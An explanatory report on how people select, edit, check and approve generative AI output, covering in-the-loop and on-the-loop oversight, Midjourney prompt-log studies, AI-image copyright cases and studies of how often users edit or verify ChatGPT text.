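# Human involvement in the use of generative AI: who selects, edits, checks and approves the output

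## What does it mean to keep a person between the tool and its use?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio, video or code in response to an instruction. Before the output is used, a person may act as an intermediary by selecting one version from several, editing it, checking it against the facts, or approving its use. This role matters beyond graphic design and office writing because technology companies and governments cite human intermediaries as a safeguard when AI is used in decisions about credit, medical care or jobs.

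### What the tools took in and gave back

The image generator Stable Diffusion came out on August 22, 2022, according to Stability AI's *Celebrating one year of Stable Diffusion*. Users typed a description and received a picture. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, stressed that its makers, unlike OpenAI with the similar DALL-E, had released the whole model, so anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could run it on their own computer.

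Midjourney, another image generator, ran on the chat service Discord. *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2023) describes how it worked in early 2023. The user typed a prompt, and a bot replied with a grid of four images. If the user liked one, they sent an "upscale" command to get a larger version.

GPT-4 took in text or images and produced text. In one example from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model was asked what was funny about a picture of a phone with a bulky old monitor plug in its charging port, and it explained the joke panel by panel. OpenAI warned in the report that the model was "not fully reliable" and advised great care in high-stakes uses. It listed human review as one possible protocol, along with giving the model additional context and avoiding such uses altogether.

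When people used generative AI tools by hand, the output appeared in a window, and they had to save the picture or copy the text into a letter themselves. A person stood between the tool and its use simply because nothing else connected the two. Businesses can remove this manual step by building a model into their own software, where the output "flows directly to end users or downstream systems" (Anthropic, 2025).

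Agents also remove the person between the tool and its use. An agent is an AI system that takes many steps by itself, such as running commands or editing files, after one instruction. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, contrast it with a basic chatbot, which produces a single output in response to a query. An agent's user faces a stream of intermediate actions that arrives faster than anyone can meaningfully review it. Axios, in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, describes an early example, OpenAI's Operator, which in a demonstration reserved a dinner table, called an Uber and bought concert tickets, but switched control back to the user for login credentials and payment details. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance where an agent will stop and ask. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*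 (2026) describes a division of labour in which the agent makes most routine decisions and people handle exceptions, high risks and cases that call for judgement about context.

### The argument

Some observers infer from early users' habit of selecting, editing and checking outputs that people want or need intermediaries, and that people will therefore remain part of consequential decisions. A consequential decision is one that seriously affects someone's health, liberty, job, income or legal position. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) lists credit approval, healthcare, employment, criminal justice and access to essential services as typical areas. The definition depends on the effect on the person, so it covers a bank's loan refusals but not its advertising posters.

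Axios collected assurances from technology executives that there will, and must, always be "humans in the loop". An Anthropic spokesperson supported this claim with usage data in which people worked on a task with the tool (57%) more often than they left the task to it (43%). Axios ended by suggesting that the promise could turn out to be a placeholder.

The short version of the argument leaves out some of what it needs. With the gaps filled in, it runs like this:

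1. Many early users selected, edited or checked the output before they used it.
2. They did so because they wanted or needed a person in that position.
3. That want or need will last as the tools improve and users gain experience.
4. It also holds where the output decides something about a person's health, liberty, job, income or legal position.
5. Therefore, people will remain part of consequential decisions.

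Each of the four premises needs a different kind of evidence. Counting can show what early users did, but their reasons are harder to establish. Midjourney's users chose among four pictures because the bot sent four, and a choice that the interface requires may not reflect a wish for a human chooser. Stated preferences help somewhat. Scientific American's *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist* reports a survey that found such a wish, but only for art. To learn whether the want or need lasts, researchers would have to observe the same kinds of users over time. They would need evidence from banks and courts to tell whether it extends to loans or prison sentences.

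The conclusion is also difficult because "part of" could mean almost anything. A person is part of the decisions whether they reverse a third of a machine's recommendations or sign all of them without reading them.

### Five roles

A selector picks one output from several or rejects them all. An editor changes the output, a checker tests whether it is right, and an approver lets it take effect. A hired professional is someone the user pays to do any of these things or to take over the whole job, with or without the same tool. One person often holds several of these roles at once.

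Two invented cases illustrate the roles. In one, the promoter of a small jazz venue asks an image generator for a concert poster. In the other, a bank's scoring program recommends refusing a loan, and a language model drafts the letter to the applicant.

| Role | Concert poster | Loan refusal letter |
|---|---|---|
| Selector | The promoter picks one of four images | A clerk picks the milder of two drafts |
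| Editor | She repairs a misspelt band name | The clerk shortens the letter and softens its opening |
| Checker | A colleague compares the date and price with the booking | A credit officer compares the stated reason with the applicant's file |
| Approver | The venue manager tells the printer to go ahead | A team leader releases the letter |
| Hired professional | A designer reworks the whole layout | An outside lawyer revises the wording |

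### In the loop and on the loop

The roles describe what a person does. The vocabulary of loops tries to capture a separate matter, whether the output waits for that person. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, trace the loop image back to diagrams of remotely controlled machines, in which information travelled from sensors to a controller and instructions went back to the machinery. A human operator could be part of that circuit. A decision about a loan has no such return path, and Wilson and colleagues would rather drop the metaphor for decisions.

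In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) keep the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" but define them by a causal test instead of a spatial image. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision that takes effect without their contribution. Baum and Laux compare this person to a gate. A person is on the loop, which they compare to being a switch, if the process produces decisions without them by default but they can step in to prevent, change or override one.

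Baum and Laux discuss an older scale of automation. At its fifth level, the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves it. At the sixth, the computer goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. The two screens might look nearly identical, but if the team leader at the bank goes home sick, no letters are sent at the fifth level, while all of them are sent at the sixth.

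The test applies to one process at a time. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change but reroutes around traffic by itself, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes. Likewise, an agent that asks permission only before it deletes files keeps a person in the loop only for deletions. A designer can also require human approval for just one outcome. *AllotNet* (2026), a system for allocating humanitarian aid, is allowed to queue cases for human review but not to reject anyone on its own.

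It also matters when the person is involved. Baum and Laux extend the term "on the loop" to people who review a system's decisions afterwards and people who set its limits beforehand. A supervisor who reads Monday's letters on Friday can improve next week's letters but can't correct Monday's before applicants receive them.

Nearly everyone interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described a human in the loop as the current default, and many expected a shift to a human on the loop. An interviewee from the energy industry spoke of building up confidence and then "incrementally" releasing the human.

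### Presence, effort and effect

Under Baum and Laux's test, a mandatory sign-off puts a person in the loop even if that person approves everything without thought. They openly accept this, because their categories describe the person's position in the process and leave open how useful the person is there. Wilson and colleagues complain that the phrase "human in the loop" is often taken as an assurance of safety. They ask what the person can see, when that person can intervene, and whether the intervention has any meaningful effect.

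Those questions call for three measures. Presence is whether a person was there to approve the output or stop the tool. Effort is how much they did, such as the minutes they spent, the words they changed and the documents they opened. Effect is whether the outcome differed from what it would have been without them. None of these can substitute for another. The promoter who dislikes three of her four images and picks the last one in two seconds has made hardly any effort, yet she has determined what the poster looks like.

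Keeping a person involved may not improve the result. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) reports research in which a human in the loop increased people's uptake of automated decisions but made the decisions less accurate.

Nominal review is approval by a person who has not examined the output well enough to reject it. Heavy workloads can cause it, and so can boredom. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated permission requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Nominal review differs from automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence that it is wrong. A credit officer with ten seconds per letter performs nominal review even if she distrusts the software. Her colleague may work hard, reading the whole file and noticing that the payslips contradict the stated reason, but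 he shows automation bias if he sides with the software anyway.

People can easily fill every role in the poster case and still produce the same poster as a program that always prints the first image. Suppose the promoter picks the top-left image because it comes first, opens it in her layout program, finds nothing to repair and closes it. Her colleague glances at the date, a designer paid for a second opinion returns the file unchanged, and the manager types "fine" on his phone.

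The refusal letter can fail in the same way, but it can also fail in a less obvious one. The clerk may spend twenty minutes on the wording, the lawyer may remove a clumsy sentence, and the credit officer may correct the applicant's name. Their work improves the letter, but the applicant still has no loan. If the officer sees only the draft and not the payslips, or has no authority to overturn the scoring program's recommendation, their edits cannot change the decision. Anyone who claims that human involvement has an effect therefore has to specify what it affects.

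An unchanged output does not prove that the review was nominal, since the officer may have read everything and rightly let the refusal stand. Baum and Laux make the same point about a person on the loop who watches without intervening. The output is the same as it would have been without them, but a defective one would have met resistance. Telling real review from nominal review takes many cases, and it is easiest when some of them contain known errors. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting such errors to see whether the reviewer catches them. They also suggest tracking whether review time drops while the approval rate stays constant, and whether disagreement with the agent declines over a long session, though they concede that such monitoring amounts to workplace surveillance. These are signs rather than proof, because a reviewer may also disagree less often when the agent has improved.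 *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) likewise describes reviewers' continued agreement with a model that has flagged its own uncertainty only as "consistent with rubber-stamping".

### What each kind of evidence can reveal

Usage logs record what people typed and what the tool returned. They cover very large numbers of users and do not depend on anyone's memory, but they end when the output leaves the tool. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), a study of Claude conversations, notes that users might edit a response outside the chat window, where the researchers could not see the changes. Even inside the tool, logs show what users did but not why. Don-Yehiya and colleagues treat an upscale command as a sign that the user was satisfied, but acknowledge that people sometimes upscale an image because it is so bad that it is funny. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction*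 (2026) lists motivation, goals outside the conversation and later learning among the things missing from public chat logs. For the loan letter, a log would show the prompt and the draft but not the team leader's involvement.

Researchers can use surveys to ask what happened after the output left the tool, and why. But people describe themselves as they see themselves, so someone who believes she always checks the facts will report that she does, even if she sometimes doesn't. For this reason, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) paired its questionnaire with an analysis of the same users' conversations.

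To measure the effect of a person's involvement, researchers need to compare outcomes with and without the person, and experiments are the most direct way to do this. Experiments are much weaker evidence of how often people choose to get involved, because the experimenter sets the conditions. In *ChatBench* (2025), for example, participants had to send the AI at least one message before they could move on, and the researchers disabled copy and paste for the question to prevent trivial conversations.

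Case records, such as loan files, audit reports and court judgments, come from real decisions that had consequences. They can show who signed, what reasons that person gave and whether someone later reversed the outcome. But disputed cases are probably over-represented among those that become public, and a signature shows that someone was involved but is little evidence of how long they looked at the file.

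## What do people do between the prompt and the finished image?

Midjourney's early users worked in public Discord channels, where their prompts, the resulting images and their follow-up commands stayed visible. Researchers copied these records in bulk, so image generators are a good place to start counting what people do after they write a prompt.

### From the prompt to the poster

Suppose the promoter of the jazz venue wants a picture of a saxophonist on a rainy street. She types a description and gets four pictures. None has the right mood, so she adds "at night, neon signs" to the prompt and gets four more. She picks one and has the program enlarge it. She notices that the saxophonist has six fingers on one hand, so she marks the hand and has the program redraw only that area, a step called inpainting. Then she opens the picture in an ordinary graphics editor and adds the band's name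 and the date.

Oppenlaender (2022) took part in online AI art communities for six months and describes a similar sequence in *The Creativity of Text-to-Image Generation*. His version includes a separate model that repairs faces, which generators of the time often rendered badly, and outpainting, which extends a picture beyond its original edges. He regards selection as a creative act in its own right. In one example, he stopped an older generator after 175 steps because unwanted details had appeared, and kept the image from step 50.

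Only the prompt is required, though. Oppenlaender also typed song lyrics, single letters and emojis into Midjourney and got attractive pictures with almost no skill or thought. A viewer can't tell from the picture whether its maker worked for days or got lucky on the first try, so measuring the effort requires a record of the process. The Midjourney logs cover roughly the first half of the process.

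| Step | What the promoter does | In the Midjourney logs of early 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Describes the picture | Yes |
| Comparison | Looks over four candidates | The pictures, but not how long she looked |
| Revision | Changes the prompt or runs it again | Yes |
| Selection | Has one picture enlarged | Yes |
| Repainting | Replaces the faulty hand | No |
| Finishing | Adds lettering in a graphics editor | No |

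### One picture in sixteen

Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected 693,528 Midjourney prompts from January 23 to March 1, 2023. They dropped prompts that contained images, were not in English, or had no text or no matching picture. That left 169,620 prompts from 30,394 users. Midjourney has changed a great deal since then, so the numbers are best read as a description of its use in early 2023.

To see how often people revised, the researchers grouped the prompts into threads, or runs of consecutive prompts in which one user tries to make one picture. Their software put two neighbouring prompts in the same thread if one contained the other, or if the words they shared made up more than 30% of the pair's words. This produced 107,051 threads with an average of 1.58 prompts each. Only 645 threads, or 0.6%, had ten or more prompts, although one had 77.

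Users enlarged a picture after 25% of the prompts. Each prompt produced four pictures, so if users enlarged only one each time, they enlarged about one picture in sixteen. The share is somewhat higher if they often enlarged two pictures from the same prompt.

People often selected images but rarely revised at length. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also report an average of 0.4 enlarged prompts per thread, which means that at most 40% of threads had any. In the other 60% or more, people stopped without enlarging anything. Some of them presumably gave up, and others were only playing.

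In the few long threads, the wording grew longer and more repetitive over the first ten prompts. It also picked up more of what Don-Yehiya and colleagues call "magic words", such as "8K" and "highly detailed", which add little to the content of the scene. Prompts that led to an enlargement averaged 16.7 words, against 14.8 for the rest. The researchers found signs of two processes. Users added details they had left out, as a promoter might by adding "neon signs", and they also learned to write in the style that got better pictures out of Midjourney, for example by adding "8K".

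Several features of the data probably make people look less involved than they were. The researchers took the prompts from one of Midjourney's "newbies" channels, where both beginners and experienced users tried things out. They removed prompts with images, which excluded people who had uploaded a sketch or an earlier result to steer the next one. The software treated a prompt rewritten in entirely new words as the start of a new thread, so some revisions look like fresh starts. The data also leave out any later repainting or lettering.

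### Longer sessions and more output

Users seem more persistent in earlier logs. In *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems*, Xie, Pan and colleagues (2023) examined 145,074 Midjourney prompts from four weeks in the summer of 2022 and 2.2 million Stable Diffusion prompts. They treated a pause of more than 30 minutes as the end of a session. The median session had four prompts on Midjourney and five on Stable Diffusion. The averages were about 10 and 14, because a minority of sessions ran very long. Web searchers, by comparison, typically enter one query per session.

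These figures are consistent with the average of 1.58, because a user can work on several pictures in one session, which makes a session broader than a thread. The users also differed. Those in the 2022 Midjourney data wrote an average of 87 prompts each, though the median was only 12, while those in the 2023 data averaged fewer than six. The number of prompts per picture probably lies between the two counts, closer to the count by thread.

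Many changes within a session were exploration rather than correction. Xie and colleagues looked at consecutive prompts that differed by one word and found that people often swapped "man" for "woman", "red" for "blue" or "cat" for "dog". A person with a definite picture in mind has little reason to turn a cat into a dog. Xie and colleagues call this exploration, and they suspect the same motive where people ran an identical prompt repeatedly. One Stable Diffusion user submitted the same prompt 1,010 times. Each run starts from random noise and gives a different picture, so the user can keep generating candidates without explaining what was wrong with the old ones.

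People can put a lot of work into selection without editing anything, but it is less clear whether that work improves the results. *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* (Zhou, Lee and Gu, 2025) compared artists on an online platform who had adopted image generators with similar artists who had not. The adopters contributed more novel works in total because they produced more, but a smaller proportion of their works was novel. Zhou and colleagues found no sign that working with the generator helped beyond this increase in volume. At first a small group of artists accounted for most of the gain, but it spread to a more diverse group after the release of Stable Diffusion. The comparison covers only the works artists put on the platform, so it doesn't measure how many candidates they rejected or how long they spent on each work.

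### Professionals and the last tenth of the work

People who make images for a living have stricter requirements than hobbyists on Discord. *Recomposer* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied eight people who create images at work, including graphic designers, an art director, an account manager and a machine learning engineer. Each brought a real task to an hour-long session. None used image generators for finished images. Only four used them at all, mainly to collect ideas early on, then threw the results away and did the rest by hand.

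Their main complaint was a lack of control and consistency. One designer had to use company-approved fonts and colours, and another had to match a character the company owned. An icon has to look like the other icons in its set, and a storyboard frame has to fit the frames around it. A visual designer said that generators "get to 90% really quickly" but that the last tenth was very difficult. A professional may therefore find an attractive picture useless and reject it, even if the jazz promoter would gladly print it.

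The same sessions suggest that a person at the keyboard doesn't necessarily determine the result, even when they put in effort. The marketing manager began by enthusiastically describing a clay style that would match her company's other graphics, but she forgot to put it in the prompt. The chat tool produced a different style, and she kept working without correcting it. She was surprised when the researchers mentioned this. The account manager wanted a picture for staff training and had not described the people in it. The model filled in their faces, uniforms and apparent demographics. He left these in place and stopped making substantial changes because, he said, he was "just reacting to what it's already created".

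Li and colleagues built Recomposer to prevent this. Before drawing anything, the program lists what the prompt leaves open and the assumptions it would make, which the user can change. Six of the eight participants changed them. But they did not want to settle everything themselves. The engineer readily answered questions about the audience for his figure but left the colours to the model because he considered himself bad at choosing them.

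Only eight people took part, all from the researchers' own organisation, so their habits are weak evidence of how illustrators work elsewhere or of demand for freelancers. Li and colleagues were also testing an alternative to the usual chat tools, and complaints about those tools supported the case for it.

The five creative professionals studied in *Protosampling* (Guo, Fitzmaurice and colleagues, 2026) were somewhat more open to using generated images as finished work. Each spent about four hours with Atelier, a program that lays out reference material and generated pictures on one large canvas. All had used generative AI before. They mostly saw Atelier as a tool for concepts, such as a pitch to a director, a storyboard, or a preview of a commercial for a client. A set designer said her finished work is physical anyway, although she had once used AI images in a final project.

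In a questionnaire, four of the five participants agreed that Atelier could be used for final products, while only one said the same of the AI tools they already used. They answered right after a guided session with the people who had built Atelier, which may have made them generous. Three of the five disagreed that they could fix faulty outputs with their current tools.

The sessions also show how much work can go on before anything is finished. One participant assembled composite shots by hand and used them as starting points for new pictures. The set designer, who wanted a brick made of clothing scraps, found a patchwork version useful because it showed her what she did not want. Two participants found prompts so hard to write that they asked Claude, a language model, to help word them. Guo and colleagues mention an earlier project in which an animation lasting only seconds took more than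 600 generations.

In November 2025, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues surveyed 50 members of Contra, a network of independent creative professionals, for *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026). Asked how much of their creative process AI supported, 27 said between 1% and 25%, 16 said between 25% and 50%, six said more than half, and one said none. Unlike the eight participants in the Recomposer study, many of these freelancers described using AI all the way through to refining work for clients. The percentages give only a rough idea of AI use in professional work, because they are the freelancers' own estimates and two people who both answer 25% may mean quite different things.

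### Edits by instruction

The promoter no longer has to fix a six-fingered hand with a brush tool. Newer models accept a picture with an instruction such as "make the jacket red" and return a changed version. If they do this reliably, she asks for the change instead of making it herself, then checks whether the model made it and whether anything else changed.

Nobody appears to have published logs of such edits on the scale of the old Midjourney data, so how far these edits have replaced manual finishing is unknown. The benchmark by Hopkins and colleagues, which divides creative work into ideation, mockup and refinement, comes closest. Its refinement prompts are instructions for specific changes to a nearly finished piece. For advertising images, professional judges scored three of the four models at 4 out of 5 or slightly higher for following these prompts, and the fourth at 3.6.

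Video models did worse, often introducing new elements when asked for a targeted edit. Google's Veo 3.1 won 61% of its comparisons at the ideation stage, more than any rival, but only 39% at refinement, where it came last, so a model that is good at creating scenes may still be bad at editing them. The scores measure how well a model follows instructions, but a client who likes the result might still pay someone to adjust the lettering.

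People can also revise a prompt mostly by choosing between pictures, using a tool that Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026) built in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*. A user who wants an icon for a hiking club, for example, chooses between a mountain, a backpack, a boot and a trail, then moves on to the next question. The program then writes the detailed prompt. In a study with 128 participants, people rated the match between the image and their intention 19.8% higher than with prompts they had written by hand, and they reported no extra workload.

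### Whose selection is it?

Who picks the image would hardly matter if every competent person picked the same one. Hopkins and colleagues tested whether 28 professionals from 13 countries would agree when comparing four models' outputs for each prompt, without knowing which model had made which. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, a statistic that ranges from 0 (no agreement between the judges' rankings) to 1 (identical rankings).

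For advertising images, agreement among the judges rose from 0.345 at ideation to 0.436 at mockup and 0.549 at refinement. Their comments suggest this was because they paid more attention to typography, which only 3% of comments mentioned at ideation but about 34% did at refinement. People tend to agree on whether they can read a headline. For landing pages, the pages where visitors first arrive on a website, agreement fell from 0.484 at ideation to 0.293 at mockup and rose only to 0.333 at refinement. By then all four models produced pages that worked, and the judges increasingly explained their choices by personal taste.

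Judges could disagree sharply about the same image. One compared an advertising image to luxury fashion photography, while another thought it looked cheap. In such a case, a different selector would choose a different image, though not necessarily a better one. Each type of work had only about five judges, so some of the disagreement may be due to chance.

### Two copyright files

Copyright applications provide some of the information missing from the logs, because people who want to register an image made with AI have to explain what they contributed. But applicants have a strong incentive to stress the human part of the work, and most people who make a picture never apply.

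American copyright law protects only works by human authors. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) traces this rule to cases that did not involve AI. In one, the court held that copyright could cover a book of revelations said to come from spiritual beings only if a human had selected and arranged them. In another, the court held that a monkey could not register the photographs it had taken, partly because the Copyright Act refers to an author's children and widow. In March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the human authorship requirement in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, where the applicant had named a machine as the author.

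Most users of image generators contribute more to the image than a monkey that takes a photograph, but less than a photographer. *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works*, from the New York State Bar Association, summarises the Copyright Office's later conclusions about these users. The Office holds that, with the technology now generally available, prompts alone do not give a person enough control to count as the author of the output. Copyright can still cover a person's own work if it remains perceptible in the output, as well as creative changes to the output and a creative selection or arrangement of its parts.

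Jason Allen's "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", a picture made with Midjourney, won the digital arts category at the Colorado State Fair in 2022, as *How Good Is the Machine at the Imitation Game* recounts. Allen told the Copyright Office that he had entered at least 624 prompts and revisions. That is about 400 times as many prompts as the average Midjourney thread contained. He then repaired flaws in Photoshop and enlarged the picture with another AI program. The Office asked him to exclude from his claim the parts that Midjourney had generated. He declined, and in September 2023 the Office's review board upheld its refusal to register the work. In the board's view, his prompts had influenced the picture, but Midjourney had produced its expressive content.

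Kent Keirsey had more success with much less work. Keirsey, the chief executive of Invoke, used the company's AI image program to make "A Single Piece of American Cheese", a stained-glass face with a third eye. He started from a generated picture, marked areas to repaint, and chose among the results each time. PetaPixel's *This is the First-Ever AI Image to Be Granted Copyright Protection* (2025) reports roughly 35 AI edits. According to Patry Copyright Blog's *Cheese and AI* (2025), the edits took ten minutes, and a reader comparing the first and final pictures might well see little difference.

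The Office rejected this application too, in August 2024, but registered the work on January 30, 2025. Mondaq's *A Landmark Ruling* reports that the Office reversed its decision after Invoke supplied a video of the whole process. The Office found enough human authorship in the selection, arrangement and coordination of the generated material, which was all Invoke had claimed. The registration does not cover the individual pieces that the AI generated, and *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork* (2025) likens the protected part to a compilation.

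Effort did not decide these cases, since Keirsey obtained copyright after ten minutes of work and Allen was refused it after 624 prompts. Keirsey claimed only the choices he could point to in particular places in the picture, while Allen claimed the whole image, including what Midjourney had drawn. The cheese picture is unusual evidence because Invoke made it to demonstrate that users of its product could obtain copyright, and few people film themselves working for a future application.

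ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI-generated image received copyright registration based on selection, coordination, and arrangement* (2025) disputes the Office's distinction between inpainting and revising a prompt for the whole picture, because inpainting also works through prompts. Inpainting gives the user more direct control over each element, but someone who revises the whole prompt may be selecting and arranging elements too. On this view, the Office should ask only whether a person made a minimally creative selection or arrangement, by whatever means. The objection has some force for users who change one detail at a time and keep the rest, but it is weaker for those who run the same prompt a thousand times and wait for a picture they like.

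The courts may settle the point in Allen's case. He sued the Copyright Office in Colorado in September 2024 and in August 2025 asked the judge to decide in his favour without a trial. He compared Midjourney to a camera, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. The government replied on January 16, 2026 with its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). It asked for judgment in its own favour, arguing that Allen was claiming expression that Midjourney had created. As of June 2026, Law360 listed no ruling.

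## How often do people edit or check machine-written text?

Generated text is harder to track than Midjourney's pictures because people usually generate it in private and then copy it into an email or report. "Editing" can also mean either that a person revises the machine's text or that the machine revises the person's. Suppose a bank clerk writes a refusal letter and asks ChatGPT to soften it, while her colleague asks ChatGPT for a letter and softens it himself. Both letters are part human and part machine, and both people might say that they used AI for editing. But only the colleague has edited machine-written text, because the clerk wrote her own letter and only has to accept or reject ChatGPT's changes.

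### Text that users bring along

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers the consumer version of ChatGPT from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. It excludes accounts that employers provide for their staff. OpenAI's economic researchers carried out the study with the Harvard economist David Deming. They analysed 1.5 million conversations without reading any, using software to sort the messages into categories, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*.

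Writing was the most common use of ChatGPT at work, making up 40% of work-related messages in June 2025, the researchers report in a passage reprinted by National Review. They also report that about two thirds of all writing messages were requests to modify text the user had supplied, for example by editing, criticising or translating it, while the rest were requests for new text. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* gives writing's share of all messages as 24%, down from 36%. On these figures, very roughly 16% of all messages were requests to change existing text and 8% were requests for new text.

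The clerk's way of working seems to be about twice as common as her colleague's. But this finding is weaker evidence of human authorship than it looks, because users may not have written the text they supply. The clerk might paste in a customer's complaint for translation, or a paragraph ChatGPT wrote for her last week. Like other usage logs, the data also don't show what she did with the answer.

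Chatterji and colleagues also sorted messages by what the user wanted. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, a regularly updated continuation of the work, defines "asking" as seeking information or clarification, "doing" as wanting ChatGPT to produce an output or perform a task, and "expressing" as sharing views or feelings without wanting information or action. In the 2025 study, 49% of messages were asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing. Doing messages produce something a person could edit before using it, such as a letter or a plan. Asking messages mostly produce answers, which a person can check but has little reason to edit.

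The Signals data now run to September 2026. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reported that people were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside work, where "asking" remained the largest class. Despite the title, this figure compares work with private life, not earlier years with later ones. It suggests that most drafts in need of an editor come from work. The data on work use are also the most limited, because Signals excludes both enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

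### Three minutes of editing

The most detailed measurements of people editing machine-written text come from an experiment more than three years old. For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals in January and February 2023. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, the predecessor of GPT-4, and about two thirds of the participants given access to it had never used it before.

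Each participant completed two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT and learned that they could use it for the second one. The other half signed up for Overleaf, an unrelated document editor, so that both groups put the same effort into signing up. Professionals from the same occupations then graded the texts from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT, and participants earned more for higher grades. Noy and Zhang also saved a snapshot of each text every minute, so they could see when a large block of text suddenly appeared and how long the participant kept working on it.

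In the group with access, 33% said they had submitted ChatGPT's first output unedited, and 53% said they had edited it. The snapshots show that those who reported editing were active for an average of 3.3 minutes after pasting in the text, and most of them for two minutes or less. They typically filled in a placeholder or moved a sentence. Those who stayed active longer did not get better grades, and ChatGPT users as a group scored no higher than the raw ChatGPT output that Noy and Zhang mixed in with the texts for grading.

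The 33% figure needs caution because Noy and Zhang's March 2023 draft put the share of unedited submissions at 68%. The final sample has only nine more people, far too few to halve the figure, so they presumably counted the answers differently. The time participants spent on the text after pasting it was about three minutes in both versions, so it is the safer number to quote.

Data in the draft also suggest that people may overestimate their own editing. Participants reported spending about a quarter of their time on editing without ChatGPT, and more than double that share with it. Those using ChatGPT took 17 minutes on average, so the reported share amounts to more than eight minutes of editing, compared with about three in the snapshots. Part of the gap may be work that didn't change the text in the box, such as reading ChatGPT's output or asking it for another version.

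Noy and Zhang also showed some participants the text they had written without ChatGPT in the first task and let them use ChatGPT to improve it. Of these participants, 19% replaced their text with ChatGPT's and 17% had ChatGPT edit it. The rest apparently left their own text unchanged.

Light editing made sense for these tasks. They called for clear, fairly generic prose and didn't require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company, and participants who finished quickly earned more per hour. A refusal letter, by contrast, has to give the right reason to the right applicant. Noy and Zhang expected people to contribute more in real jobs. When they contacted participants again two weeks later, about a third of those not using ChatGPT at work said it was no use in their job, mostly because it didn't know their customers or products.

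Similar measurements from ordinary workplaces are hard to get because researchers need both the tool's draft and the version the person sent.

### Editing to sound like oneself

Interviews can't measure how often people edit or check machine-written text, but they help explain why someone would rework a text even if a stranger would grade it no higher afterwards. For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues interviewed 27 people from 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria between July and October 2023, all of whom used generative AI for work at least three times a week.

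They made many of their edits for reasons other than correcting errors. A sales lead with dyslexia answered most emails with ChatGPT because its English was so good, then changed the replies "to sound like me". An operations manager revised messages that made the sender "seem like you're a robot". A business adviser added enough of their own vocabulary to make it hard for readers to tell where the text came from. A trainer in the power sector, concerned about copyright and plagiarism, reworked manuals so that they could "claim" them. Noy and Zhang's graders had never met the writers, so they couldn't reward a text for sounding like its author.

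The 15 American and Canadian professionals in *Context Collapse* (Moss, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) varied more in how much they changed the text. A legal manager moved every response into a word processor and adjusted it to his own style. A physician had saved hundreds of pages of personal writing in ChatGPT's memory. When a university department wanted answers for an Instagram feature, the physician found that ChatGPT's version sounded "exactly like me" and needed minimal changes. If a tool can imitate a person's voice that well, the person loses a common reason to edit its answers, even though they may still contain mistakes.

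Others settled for text that was good enough for its purpose. A web content writer told Moss and colleagues that customers surely check the text for serious problems, though they rarely ask for revisions any more. This assumption is risky because if the customer also relies on the writer to check, neither of them will have done it.

Abdulhamid and colleagues use "release work" to mean making a draft safe to send to a client. In a Kenyan law firm, a librarian compares legislation with the official Gazette, and the lawyers treat ChatGPT's answers only as a starting point before they return to the statutes. A financial consultant gives three AI tools the same prompt and compares the results. A sales and marketing lead found that the links a tool had cited led nowhere, and had to look for real sources to defend a claim that seemed correct. A power sector trainer warned that in a field outside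 your expertise, "you cannot review it, you cannot check".

Most of these people deal directly with clients and would suffer for a mistake. They were also included in the study because they used AI often. They describe how careful checking works, but their accounts can't be used to estimate how common it is.

### Surveys on checking

Researchers have mostly studied how often people edit or check machine-written text by asking them. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), from Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. The sample matched the population on age, gender, race, region and income. In one question, the researchers asked respondents to write in their own words whether they check the results of generative AI and, if so, why and how, and received 890 usable answers.

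Of these, 75% reported checking at least sometimes and 24% rarely or never. The 75% includes people who said they always check (13% of all answers), people who in effect answered "yes" without saying how often (28%), and people who said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know (11%).

A quarter of the answers mentioned comparing the result with another source. People searched the web, opened the links the tool provided, asked a second AI tool or consulted someone who knew the subject. Others read the text for relevance, grammar or tone, which may improve it but doesn't test whether it is true. Comparing two AI tools is a weaker test than opening the original source, because both tools can repeat the same mistake.

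Kelley and colleagues see a problem with checking only suspicious results, because an error that looks plausible goes unchecked. Lawyers who have filed invented citations in court may well have seen nothing odd about them. Researchers can plant errors to test whether people who do check find them.

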